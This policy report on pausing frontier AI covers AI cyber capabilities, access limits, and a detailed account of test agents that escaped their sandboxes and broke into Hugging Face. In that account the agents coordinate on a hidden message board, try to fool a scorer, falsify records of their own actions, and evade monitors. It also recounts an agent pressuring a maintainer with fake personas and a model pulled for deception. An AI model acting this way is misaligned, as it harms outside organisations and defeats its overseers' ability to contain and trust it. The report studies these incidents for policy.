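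These networks were easier to attack than many real ones because they had no staff watching for intruders and the model faced no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks once it has access to them, but that these tests don't show whether it could break into a well-defended one.

OpenAI restricted its own model differently. On 7 August, it said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level in its safety framework. On 1 September it decided that Astra had. Under the criteria in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model qualifies if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds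 of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

Two days later OpenAI released the model widely as GPT-6 Astra, in a form meant to refuse advanced cyber requests. A small group of testers got the stronger cyber functions, and OpenAI planned to extend them to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. This restriction affects most customers little because it covers only one kind of work, but it depends on the model reliably refusing those requests. Anthropic's original restriction did not, because it kept the public from using its model at all.

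Anthropic has since moved closer to OpenAI's arrangement. In May 2026 it wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to release such a model to the public. Less than three weeks later it released Fable 5 without access to the cyber capabilities, according to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic CEO says government should be able to block new models* (2026). In October it opened three levels of access for vetted security professionals. Anthropic's safeguards may have improved quickly between the May statement and the release, or it may have lowered its standard, and outsiders have little means of telling which.

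### How long the restriction buys time

An access limit works only until someone else offers the same ability without one. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which AISI also counts among the April 2026 advances, completed the 32-step attack in three of ten attempts, the same result as the first version of Mythos Preview. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports AISI's view that the gains were not confined to one family of models. Because GPT-5.5 was a closed model, OpenAI could monitor its users and cut them off. The limit fails more completely once a comparable open-weight model appears, because nobody can supervise the copies.

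AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, estimates how long that takes. AISI compared two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with older closed models. On short tests of particular skills, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. On the simulated networks, it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier, though AISI treats this result as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. AISI therefore puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025.

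With a lag of that length, counted from the announcement of Mythos Preview on 7 April, an open-weight equivalent would appear between early August and early November 2026. An equivalent of GPT-6 Astra would appear between early January and early April 2027. These dates are not forecasts. AISI warns that its estimate does not show whether open models will repeat the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

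A later test by AISI and its American counterpart suggests that they had not repeated it by the summer. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 set a new high for open-weight models by beating GLM-5.2, but was far behind the leading American models at developing attacks. This is compatible with the estimate, because Kimi K3's developer had planned to publish the weights at the end of July, less than four months after the Mythos announcement. The Decoder suggests that distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, may explain the gap. If open-weight developers rely on distillation, withholding a closed model from the public would also slow down its imitators, and the limit would last longer than the average lag implies.

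Defenders would still have better tools than attackers after the lag had passed, because the best models would have improved in the meantime. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of cyber task the best models could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, models four to seven months ahead can handle tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long. But an attacker doesn't need the best model if an older one is good enough for the target, and many targets are poorly defended. Open models may also be cheap to run. A long run on AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with the older Claude models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with the less capable DeepSeek V4-Pro.

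In the earlier risk formula, *e* was the share of a pathway's risk that a measure removes. For an access limit, *e* falls over time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a limit prevents 90% of the harm from a new ability for six months and none after that. Over a year it prevents about 45%, assuming attacks would otherwise come at a steady rate. To prevent more, defenders have to use the six months to make later attacks fail.

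### What defenders did with the time

A lag of four to seven months leaves room for the 90-day convention, but not much. If someone finds a flaw on the first day and publishes it after 90 days, users then have one to four months to install the patch. If someone finds it two months in, a four-month lag will end before the details are public. Individual repairs can be much faster. Anthropic says a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview takes two weeks to patch on average.

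The difficulty is the number of vulnerabilities. Anthropic used the model to search more than 1,000 open-source projects. Anyone can read and reuse the code of such projects, and volunteers often maintain it. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) quotes the company's early count of reports and patches. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reviews the public records again almost five months after the launch.

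| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | Almost five months after launch |
|---|---|---|
| Found by Anthropic's models, many not yet checked | 23,019 | 26,153 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | about 2,550 |
| Recorded as fixed | 97 | 202 |

At the average pace of those months, Anthropic would need almost four more years to report the rest. This backlog overstates the danger, because many of the findings are minor and some are false alarms. Where Garrity could compare ratings, the model had rated 91.5% of the flaws serious, and the maintainers agreed on only 51.3%. Anthropic's dashboard also lists 421 fixes, more than twice as many as its ledger. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data about software flaws, but the security specialist Bruce Schneier has no such product to sell and is just as doubtful. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, he objects that almost none of the flaws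 had patches and that Anthropic asks people to trust figures they can't check.

Even on the more generous count, people had fixed fewer than 2% of the findings. The cause is a shortage of people to reproduce each flaw, judge its severity, write to the maintainers and design a patch that breaks nothing else. Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

Companies repairing their own software did much better. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Users of a separate Anthropic security tool, which runs on a weaker model that anyone can buy, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to companies being able to change their own code without going through outside volunteers. So the head start helped organisations that already had security engineers far more than the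 projects everyone depends on. Anthropic's spending is similarly skewed, with up to $100 million in credits for using the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

### The argument from computer security

People who oppose a halt can draw an attractive argument from this history. For almost forty years, attackers have had tools that could do enormous damage, and society has coped without banning computers or research into their flaws. Defenders found faults, repaired them, limited what intruders could reach and recovered from the attacks that got through. The benefits of networking far exceeded the losses. An AI model that finds flaws is a more powerful tool of the same kind, as useful for repair as for attack. On this view, governments and companies should restrict the model for a while, strengthen defences and let development continue.

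Events in 2026 lend this some support. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* records the sceptics' point that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests and launched without causing a catastrophe. This is evidence against the most alarming predictions, but not strong evidence that the safeguards worked. Attackers may have been slow to change their methods, or good test results may not carry over to defended networks.

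Societies that "coped" with cyberattacks also suffered a lot of harm. Anthropic mentions an estimate that cybercrime costs the world around $500 billion a year, though it calls the figure hard to establish. People tolerate these losses because they are spread across many victims, most of whom recover. The argument shows that a society can live with a steady stream of moderate damage. To count against a halt, it must also hold for sudden and severe damage, and for systems that behave very differently from the worm.

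### An adversary that adapts

The Morris worm was a fixed program, so it became harmless once people had repaired the flaws it used. Human attackers have always looked for another way in, but finding one takes time and skill. With a capable model, they need less of both. While OpenAI was testing how well Astra could exploit known flaws, the model found and exploited two that nobody had reported. Repairing one flaw therefore gains defenders less time than it used to against an attacker with such a model.

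Layered defence is less affected because it doesn't require anyone to know which flaw an attacker will use. An intruder who gets in through an unknown flaw can still set off an alarm or run into a locked account. The lack of active defenders in AISI's simulated networks is therefore a serious gap in the evidence, and AISI is building better-defended networks to try to fill it.

Attackers also adapt to a model's own safeguards. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to get round the rules, compared with 59% for its predecessor. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have a nearly 60% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI has other safeguards that might detect repeated attempts. Still, an improvement that sounds large may stop careless users but only delay patient attackers,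 against whom the separate software that monitors conversations and accounts matters more than the refusal rate.

OpenAI lists unauthorised action by the model itself as a second pathway to severe cyber harm, alongside misuse by people. The break-in at Hugging Face is an example of such action. Vetting customers has no effect on this pathway. OpenAI relies on training the model to respect limits and on monitoring what it does, including the reasoning it writes out as it works.

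The condition that engineers can find a fault and fix it is harder to meet with AI models than with ordinary programs. A flaw in an ordinary program sits in particular lines of code, and once someone has corrected them, the program will behave the same way in use as it did in the test. A model's tendencies are spread over an enormous number of weights. Developers can train against a bad tendency, but they have to judge the result from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) admits that this has become harder. When testers told Astra to do badly on purpose, the monitors did not detect it, and the model could sometimes evade them during sabotage tasks. OpenAI stresses that it had instructed the model to evade the monitors, and that Astra breaks security restrictions less often than its predecessor. The tests therefore show that monitoring can fail, but they do not show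 that Astra is trying to defeat it. Because a model can pass a test without having been repaired, the history of the Morris worm offers no precedent for fixing this kind of fault.

### Damage that nobody can undo

A backup can restore lost files, but it can't make stolen data secret again or revive a patient who died because a hospital's computers were down. Computer security improves when defenders learn from an attack and get another chance. The comparison is therefore persuasive for fraud and ordinary extortion, but much less so for an attack that disables power and water across a region for weeks.

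Some steps in AI development itself are irreversible. AISI says that publishing a dangerous model's weights creates a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse. In its tests, the safeguards on the two open-weight models provided little protection. Stealing a closed model's weights would be just as irreversible, so a single successful cyberattack could undo the access limit meant to prevent such attacks.

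Recovery can still help, but these cases show that it can't be the main safeguard against a few kinds of event, which developers and governments have to prevent. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* goes some way towards this by requiring safeguards during the development of any model at the Critical level, whether or not the company plans to release it. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development while it strengthened its safeguards. A measure aimed at one pathway can therefore slow frontier work without ending it, although here OpenAI both writes the rule and decides when it has complied.

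### Defenders who need the same capability

Restricting a dangerous biological skill inconveniences some vaccine researchers, but a limit on finding software flaws affects almost everyone who defends a computer, because defenders have to find the same flaws that attackers look for. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how AISI used frontier models to look for weaknesses in its own systems. A small water company or a volunteer programmer has a similar need but is less likely than AISI to be on a list of approved users.

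Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned its safeguards may also interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security. Vetting more users would reduce this problem but increase the chance of giving access to someone who shouldn't have it. Anthropic proposes a different remedy, public help for critical infrastructure operators that lack resources, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. That would increase the number of people doing repairs, who are in short supply.

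During a halt, defenders could keep using existing models, which have already found far more flaws than people can fix. For now, a better model would mostly add to the backlog of unfixed ones, except where it could also write and check the patches. A halt would also prevent the next jump in attacking ability. On this pathway, a temporary halt therefore has a clear purpose, to let repairs catch up with discovery, and outsiders could measure progress by counting the flaws that remain.

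A halt to frontier AI development would have to be worldwide to do this. If only the American companies stopped, their lead of four to seven months could disappear in about that time, and defenders could end up worse off than with an access limit alone.

A less restrictive rule could also provide the same time for repairs. Developers could hold back each large increase in attacking ability from general release until the most important software had been patched, and governments could pay for the people needed to write the patches. The rule would have to cover open-weight releases, which makes international agreement hard, but developers could still improve models at everything else. However, Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's cyber ability to its general skill at coding and reasoning, so the rule might have to rely on access limits and refusals, with the weaknesses of both. Those weaknesses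 seem tolerable for attacks by people, as long as repair is fast enough, but are much harder to accept where the model is the attacker.

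## The Hugging Face incident and the standard for proving loss of control

The attackers in the Hugging Face incident of July 2026 were AI agents that nobody had asked to attack. OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could exploit software flaws. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, and the other was an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent receives a program with a known flaw and instructions to use that flaw to retrieve hidden data, called the "flag".

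OpenAI placed each agent in a sandbox, a computing environment closed off from the rest of the network. It switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber requests to see the models' full ability. The agents had no direct connection to the internet, but they could fetch software from an internal package store, and they got out through that store.

### How agents under test came to attack a company

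Most of the detail comes from two August 2026 reports: OpenAI's own technical report and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Two METR researchers and a colleague from Redwood Research wrote the second report after six days at OpenAI's offices.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
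|---|---|---|
| 8–26 May | Left each other notes in the package store and used it to reach the internet | An internal team saw some of this |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the store | Staff investigated an alert and let the test continue |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the store until it failed | OpenAI repaired and rebuilt it, then resumed testing |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again and set up new message boards | |
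| 10–13 July | Found exposed credentials and broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face disclosed the attack |
| 19–20 July | Broke further into OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI investigated an alert, stopped the test and told Hugging Face |

The trouble began with tasks that agents could not do. In May one agent needed files from the internet, which it couldn't reach, so it tried to break into the package store to get them. ExploitGym contained many impossible tasks, though OpenAI had not meant to set any. Of its 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in separate sandboxes and meant to keep them apart, but about 1,200 found a message board in a corner of the package store where they could read each other's notes. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and 93% of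 the tasks they discussed were among the 198 that no model has solved.

The agents worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, which took them less than four hours according to Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary by one of the investigators. They could have submitted these flags and received full marks. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym, and their written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to check how each agent had obtained its flag. OpenAI was not running such a check, but hundreds of the agents looked for ways to fool it. METR concludes that the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, was mainly a search for clues about the scorer. OpenAI describes the aim more simply, as finding the solutions online.

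On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials in public data and posted them on the board. Agents got into the company's servers the next day. In under 13 hours they went from running commands on one server to having administrator-level access to several groups of machines. About 700 agents took part. They copied four private code repositories and some private data. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports tens of thousands of automated actions over the weekend.

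OpenAI was the last to act. Early on 12 July a large share of the runs ended at the same moment, including those of all the main coordinators, and METR does not know why. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face also told law enforcement about the intrusion, without knowing who was responsible. After learning of the attack, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached any OpenAI data. It connected the attack with its own test only on 20 July, after agents had set off an alert on its network.

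The break-in lasted about two days, and OpenAI took another week to learn that its own agents were behind it. Shutting down the research model took even longer. OpenAI's staff reported by 23 July that they had shut down all work with that family of models, but they later found another version in use and shut it down on 29 July.

### Four claims of rising strength

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered a second incident on 28 July, when it noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. AISI's *Incident Report* describes an exercise in which seven models attempted cyber challenges in 122 runs. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software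 project and created fake people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

On these figures, nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%) included unauthorised actions, compared with one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 (3%). The difference is hard to interpret because most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and the runs were not independent, since later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

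Incidents like these can support claims of very different strength. The table below ranks four such claims by strength. The ranking is this report's own, and OpenAI, METR and AISI do not use it.

| Claim | OpenAI's agents | AISI's test runs |
|---|---|---|
| The system disobeyed | Yes. Its instructions allowed only one way of getting the flag | Partly. Agents exceeded the task, but nobody had specifically forbidden what they did |
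| It left its intended environment | Yes, both before and after the repair | No. AISI had allowed internet access |
| It continued despite efforts to stop it | Partly. Agents got round the repair but did not resist shutdown, as far as anyone has reported | Partly. One agent persisted after people objected |
| Ordinary means could not stop it | No | No |

Disobedience is the easiest claim to establish. The agents acknowledged in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and they joined in because they expected the results to help the other agents. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". It could still have disobeyed, because all four claims concern whether people can direct and stop a system, and they may be unable to do either even if the system has no malice.

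The evidence on persistence is more mixed. OpenAI resumed testing on 7 July with the repaired store, and just after midnight agents reached the internet again, this time through previously unknown flaws. Most of these agents were new, and nobody had yet tried to shut them down. But OpenAI had trained the research model during the weeks when an earlier message board and a route to the internet existed, and rebuilding the store to delete the messages could not remove habits that training had already reinforced.

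When Hugging Face revoked the agents' access, the ones whose reasoning METR describes did not appear to resist. One decided to wait until the service recovered, and another told the board that a key no longer worked. More worryingly, agents developed ways to falsify the record of their own actions, and METR found small successful trials of these techniques in about 7% of the transcripts. The agents were trying to deceive the automated scorer, but the same techniques could hide activity from people.

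AISI's case shows that a system can persist without having escaped. When someone publicly challenged the agent's code, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity.

Ordinary means seem to have been enough to stop the agents in both incidents. Hugging Face revoked credentials. OpenAI ended the runs, deleted 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and rebuilt the affected machines. AISI ended all its runs within an hour of the alert, although the unauthorised activity had begun three days earlier. Neither incident was a loss of control in the strict sense, because people regained control and the effort and damage involved were bearable.

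For OpenAI, this conclusion rests mainly on the company's own account. It hired outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings. But it limited METR's independent inquiry to events up to 13 July and excluded the effectiveness of its own safeguards and response. METR also had far more material than it could read, so it relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. Instances of that model had made up about 5% of the attackers. METR noticed no lies in the analysis but says it might have missed some.

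### Poor engineering or failing containment?

Much of what went wrong at OpenAI was ordinary security failure. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings. Agents shared one store and one set of credentials, although they were supposed to be isolated. Responders knew in June that the agents were using the store as a message board, but the people in charge of the July repair did not understand why this mattered. Engineers know how to fix all of these faults. The Breakthrough Journal essay treats such incidents as fixable faults when it compares them with test flights.

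OpenAI has some evidence that better safeguards would have worked. Its commercial models run with instructions and surrounding software that the test lacked. When OpenAI added these afterwards, the models' tendency to attack computer infrastructure during ExploitGym fell more than 100-fold in some experiments. OpenAI also says its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. These results are encouraging, but OpenAI obtained them after it knew what to look for.

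Running more agents can cancel out even a hundredfold improvement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each agent has an independent one-in-10,000 chance of escaping and a company runs 20,000 agents. The chance of at least one escape is then about 86%. If each agent's chance becomes 100 times smaller, the chance of at least one escape falls to about 2%, but it returns to 86% if the company runs two million agents. OpenAI's agents did worse than this calculation assumes because one agent's discovery soon became available to hundreds of others.

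The more worrying reading is that containment fails as models become more capable, and the failed repair is good evidence for it. OpenAI's engineers knew that agents had taken over the store, and they closed the routes they had found, but agents found new ones almost at once. OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model and found that attempts to probe forbidden systems became more common as training went on. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly level, but the more serious kind rose sharply. Agents with more time to reason were also more likely to join the message board. Developers are deliberately training models to persist and cooperate, so this problem may grow as the models become more useful.

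AISI's experience supports the same conclusion. It had considered open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. AISI can easily correct this mistake, but if models keep improving quickly, every testing organisation will have to keep noticing when precautions that used to be reasonable are no longer enough.

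OpenAI spent part of August strengthening its research systems. In September another agent got through a gap in its internet restrictions and asked a public chatbot a question. This was far less harmful than breaking into a company, and OpenAI noticed it, but it still counts against the idea that one round of competent repairs would solve the problem.

Poor engineering is enough to explain the July attack, without any general law about containment. Two escapes at one company can't show whether containment is getting harder over time. If ordinary security is keeping up, newer models should escape less often from the latest environments, and staff should notice the remaining escapes sooner. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes teams of the company's strongest models that continuously try to reach the internet, break out of their sandboxes and contact agents they are supposed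 to be isolated from. If OpenAI published the success rate for each model and each version of the defences, outsiders could see whether the defences were keeping up with the models.

### Evidence that arrives in time

It is unsafe to wait for proof that ordinary means have failed. As long as people manage to stop every system, an opponent of a halt can say that ordinary means work, and the first clear exception could be a catastrophe. Until then, the record will consist almost entirely of recoveries whether or not the danger is growing, so a long list of successful shutdowns is less reassuring than it seems.

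Supporters of a halt can misuse the same fact. If they treat every contained incident as a warning and no result as reassurance, nothing could count against their view. Both sides need evidence that could support either view, and they should agree on how to interpret it before they see it.

Such evidence can be informative without being conclusive, even when people contained the incident. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that security is keeping up with AI or falling behind. They put the probability of another escape within two months of a major repair at 20% if security is keeping up and 60% if it is falling behind. If an escape happens in that time, they should raise the probability that security is falling behind from 50% to 75%. These numbers are invented, and someone who thinks an escape is about equally likely in both cases should hardly change their mind.

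Ordinary means work if people can notice a problem and stop it before the system does irreversible damage, so the most direct thing to measure is how long each takes. In July the agents got from the internet into Hugging Face in about three days and took over several groups of machines within another day. OpenAI took 12 days from the renewed internet access to stop the test, which was far too slow. The damage stayed limited because Hugging Face defended itself and because the agents were looking for clues about a test score.

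OpenAI has since set itself much shorter response times. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity, and they stop the work if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, as eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* also reports. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that a newer mechanism stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of being ordered to. An hour would have been ample in July, but it would be too long against a system that could do the same damage in ten minutes. A stopping mechanism also helps only once someone has noticed a problem.

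Counting the safeguards that failed in each incident would show how close it came to getting past all of them, which a count of incidents does not. OpenAI's barriers failed to keep the agents in, its staff did not act on early alerts, and its repair did not hold. Another company's defences ended the attack. In AISI's most serious case, the last safeguard was a volunteer who read the code carefully. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success "was narrow". If future incidents reach the last safeguard more often, that will be a stronger argument for a halt than a rise in minor misbehaviour.

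Near misses are also frequent enough to study. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies. METR wants the companies to log them systematically and have independent researchers investigate, or at least review, the most serious ones, including how the behaviour arose in training. Raw totals would be misleading, because companies will record more incidents as they run more agents and monitor them better. AISI's figures are useful because they include the number of runs as well as the number that went wrong.

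### Making developers show safety first

A safety case avoids part of the dilemma by making the developer prove safety, as Carlsmith recommends. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular context. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already proposed that AI developers be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop as well as deploy.

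OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, agreed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability, which makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. Its guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and incident investigation. By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases into its own work.

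The July test shows what a safety case might add. OpenAI would have had to argue roughly as follows:

1. The agents can leave their sandboxes only through the package store.
2. The agents cannot break through the store.
3. So the agents cannot reach anyone else's computers.

The second step depends on how good the models are at finding unknown flaws, which is what OpenAI was running ExploitGym to learn. The argument for the test's safety would therefore have assumed an answer that OpenAI didn't yet have. A careful reviewer could have spotted this without predicting anything about Hugging Face, and could have asked OpenAI to remove the connection or add barriers that would hold even if the models proved to be excellent attackers. Once staff discovered in July that agents had taken over the store, OpenAI would also have had to explain why the repaired version was safe before resuming the tests.

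This requirement falls between a targeted measure and a halt, since development continues only as long as developers can make the case. A developer's inability to make a convincing case would be the evidence for stopping, so supporters of a halt would not need to prove in advance that every narrower measure fails.

The effect of requiring a case depends on how convincing it has to be. If regulators demanded the standard of a nuclear plant now, probably no frontier run would pass and the requirement would amount to a halt, while a much lower standard could reduce it to paperwork. OpenAI also writes its own cases and reviews them through an internal advisory group, with oversight from a committee of its foundation's board. METR's inquiry suggests that outsiders can learn a great deal in a few days when a company cooperates, but a reviewer who can refuse permission would need to be able to choose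 what to examine.

Monitoring may provide a more definite stopping rule. If people can no longer tell what a model is doing from its reasoning and actions, they can't rely on noticing trouble in time. OpenAI has found that monitoring becomes harder as models improve. According to the Greek news site InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the company proposes that developers should have to meet criteria centred on whether people can monitor a model before taking it past a first capability limit. A developer could fail such a test while its model was still easy to switch off, so the test is a much better trigger for a stop than a demonstration that switching off no longer works.

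### What the companies stopped

OpenAI has stopped parts of its own work several times. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one pause, made before the company knew of its role in the Hugging Face attack. Staff using a model trained for long tasks had seen failures that the company's earlier tests missed. OpenAI suspended access, built new tests and monitoring, and restored limited access. It published this account on 20 July, the same day it linked its agents to the attack.

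On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model behind the attack, and of models derived from it, and then put the weights in restricted storage. This was its most complete stop, but it covered only one family of models, which OpenAI had never planned to sell.

In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI used the time to strengthen its research systems and test them against attacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the company held back its largest planned run for longer while it gathered evidence from smaller ones, and restarted that run on 28 August. These pauses followed the Hugging Face attack and early signs that Astra might reach the highest cyber risk level.

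The September escape led to a broader pause, in which OpenAI suspended training, evaluation and tool-using work for its most capable models. People could still use its released products.

A few days later, OpenAI dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it said was not among the models it had paused. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave two reasons. The model was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra, sometimes misreporting what it had or hadn't done. It also continued with tasks without asking permission and sometimes turned to outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

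On the four-claim scale, these test results support only the claim of disobedience. Ordinary testing caught the problem before release, which is a point in favour of narrower measures. But OpenAI intends to reuse the same base model for further reinforcement learning, so it kept most of what it had built when it abandoned the product. Cancelling a release also does not address risks inside the company, where the July attack began.

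As of December 2026, development continues under tighter rules. OpenAI says it now considers training frontier models responsible only without live internet access. It requires a safety review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release. In InfoCom's report of 1 December, OpenAI refers to its pause of the most capable models in the past tense, as a decision that had made it lose ground to competitors. It is less clear when each run resumed, or whether all of them have. Anthropic said its six-week delay in pre-training new models was unrelated to any security incident.

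These stops show that a developer can halt part of its frontier work at short notice without withdrawing its existing products. They are weaker evidence that voluntary stops would be enough. OpenAI decided what each pause covered and when it had done enough to resume. It complains that it had to make these decisions without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. It now wants common standards that would require every company to prove its safeguards before crossing a set level of capability. Its proposal leaves open who would enforce the standards, how they would do so, and what part governments would play.

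## Bills and proposals on self-improving AI and superintelligence

A law could make such stops compulsory. In the autumn of 2026, Amodei, Representative Ro Khanna, and Sanders and Casar each proposed rules that specifically cover recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build other AI systems. Khanna would ban it until federal safeguards exist. Sanders and Casar would stop it along with all other advanced AI development, while Amodei would only slow it.

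### A targeted measure that could reach the whole frontier

A rule against automated AI research is a targeted measure in form, because people could still build new models themselves, as they did with little help from AI until recently.

This pathway is unusual because a model that helps build its successor harms nobody by doing so. The danger comes mainly from speed. If new models arrive faster than people can study them, biologists have no time to repeat a laboratory trial, programmers fall further behind on patches, and the people monitoring a model know less about it. In the earlier risk formula, faster research lowers *e*, the effectiveness of the measures, on every pathway, and probably raises *u*, the risk from pathways nobody has identified. So anyone who opposes a halt and relies on narrower measures has a strong reason to want this pathway closed.

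Closing this pathway would interfere with how developers already work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. If a law took all of that help away, a year's progress would take almost two years. That would slow frontier development severely but not stop it. According to Amodei, no model can yet build its successor without people, so a law that covered only AI development without human involvement would change almost nothing today.

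Most real cases fall between these readings. Suppose a model proposes a hundred experiments, runs them, picks the best result and writes the new training code, and a researcher then reads a summary and approves it. The researcher did very little of the work. A law that counts this as human research will ban almost nothing, but one that counts it as self-improvement will require inspectors to know what every model inside the company is doing, because a model can give the same coding help on a billing system or a training run.

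A strict ban will also become more disruptive the later it is introduced. Developers who had let AI write most of their research code for several years might be unable to continue without it, so a ban at that point could in effect halt their work.

### Amodei's two essays

"Pacing" became the usual word for policies short of a stop, but people define it differently. In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when developers in a given jurisdiction build AI above a specified level of capability, so a halt would count as pacing with a very late date. Amodei uses the word more narrowly. He wrote in his first essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that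 pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei warns against racing ahead on AI models*.

That essay appeared in September 2026. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, two developments had hardened his position. AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He warned that within six to 12 months more powerful misaligned agents might create persistent botnets (networks of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He also thought that an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, provided that researchers used the time to work on alignment. He proposed three steps:

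1. Each company would give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. The United States would seek coordination with China while keeping its controls on chip exports.

The second essay, published on 30 November, turned this into an outline for legislation. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) summarises its five principles, which would apply to companies at or near the frontier:

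1. Developers would have to assess the risks when they begin training a new frontier model and when they begin using it internally, as well as before they release it. They would also have to disclose serious incidents.
2. A government agency, or third parties it authorises, would test and audit models. If a model posed an unacceptable risk, the authorities could block its release, its training or its use inside the company.
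3. Independent evaluators would get access close to that of employees.
4. After a large gain in capability, developers would wait about 60 to 90 days before using the new model to improve the next generation. The agency could extend the wait.
5. Models that reached a given level of capability would have to meet matching standards of safety and security, and the authorities could stop the training or deployment of any that did not.

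States could pass stricter laws in most areas, and a company that complied would still be liable for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care.

The second and fifth principles would let officials stop a particular training run, which goes further than the word "pacing" suggests. Depending on how strict it was, the agency could approve every run or, without any new law, bring development close to a halt.

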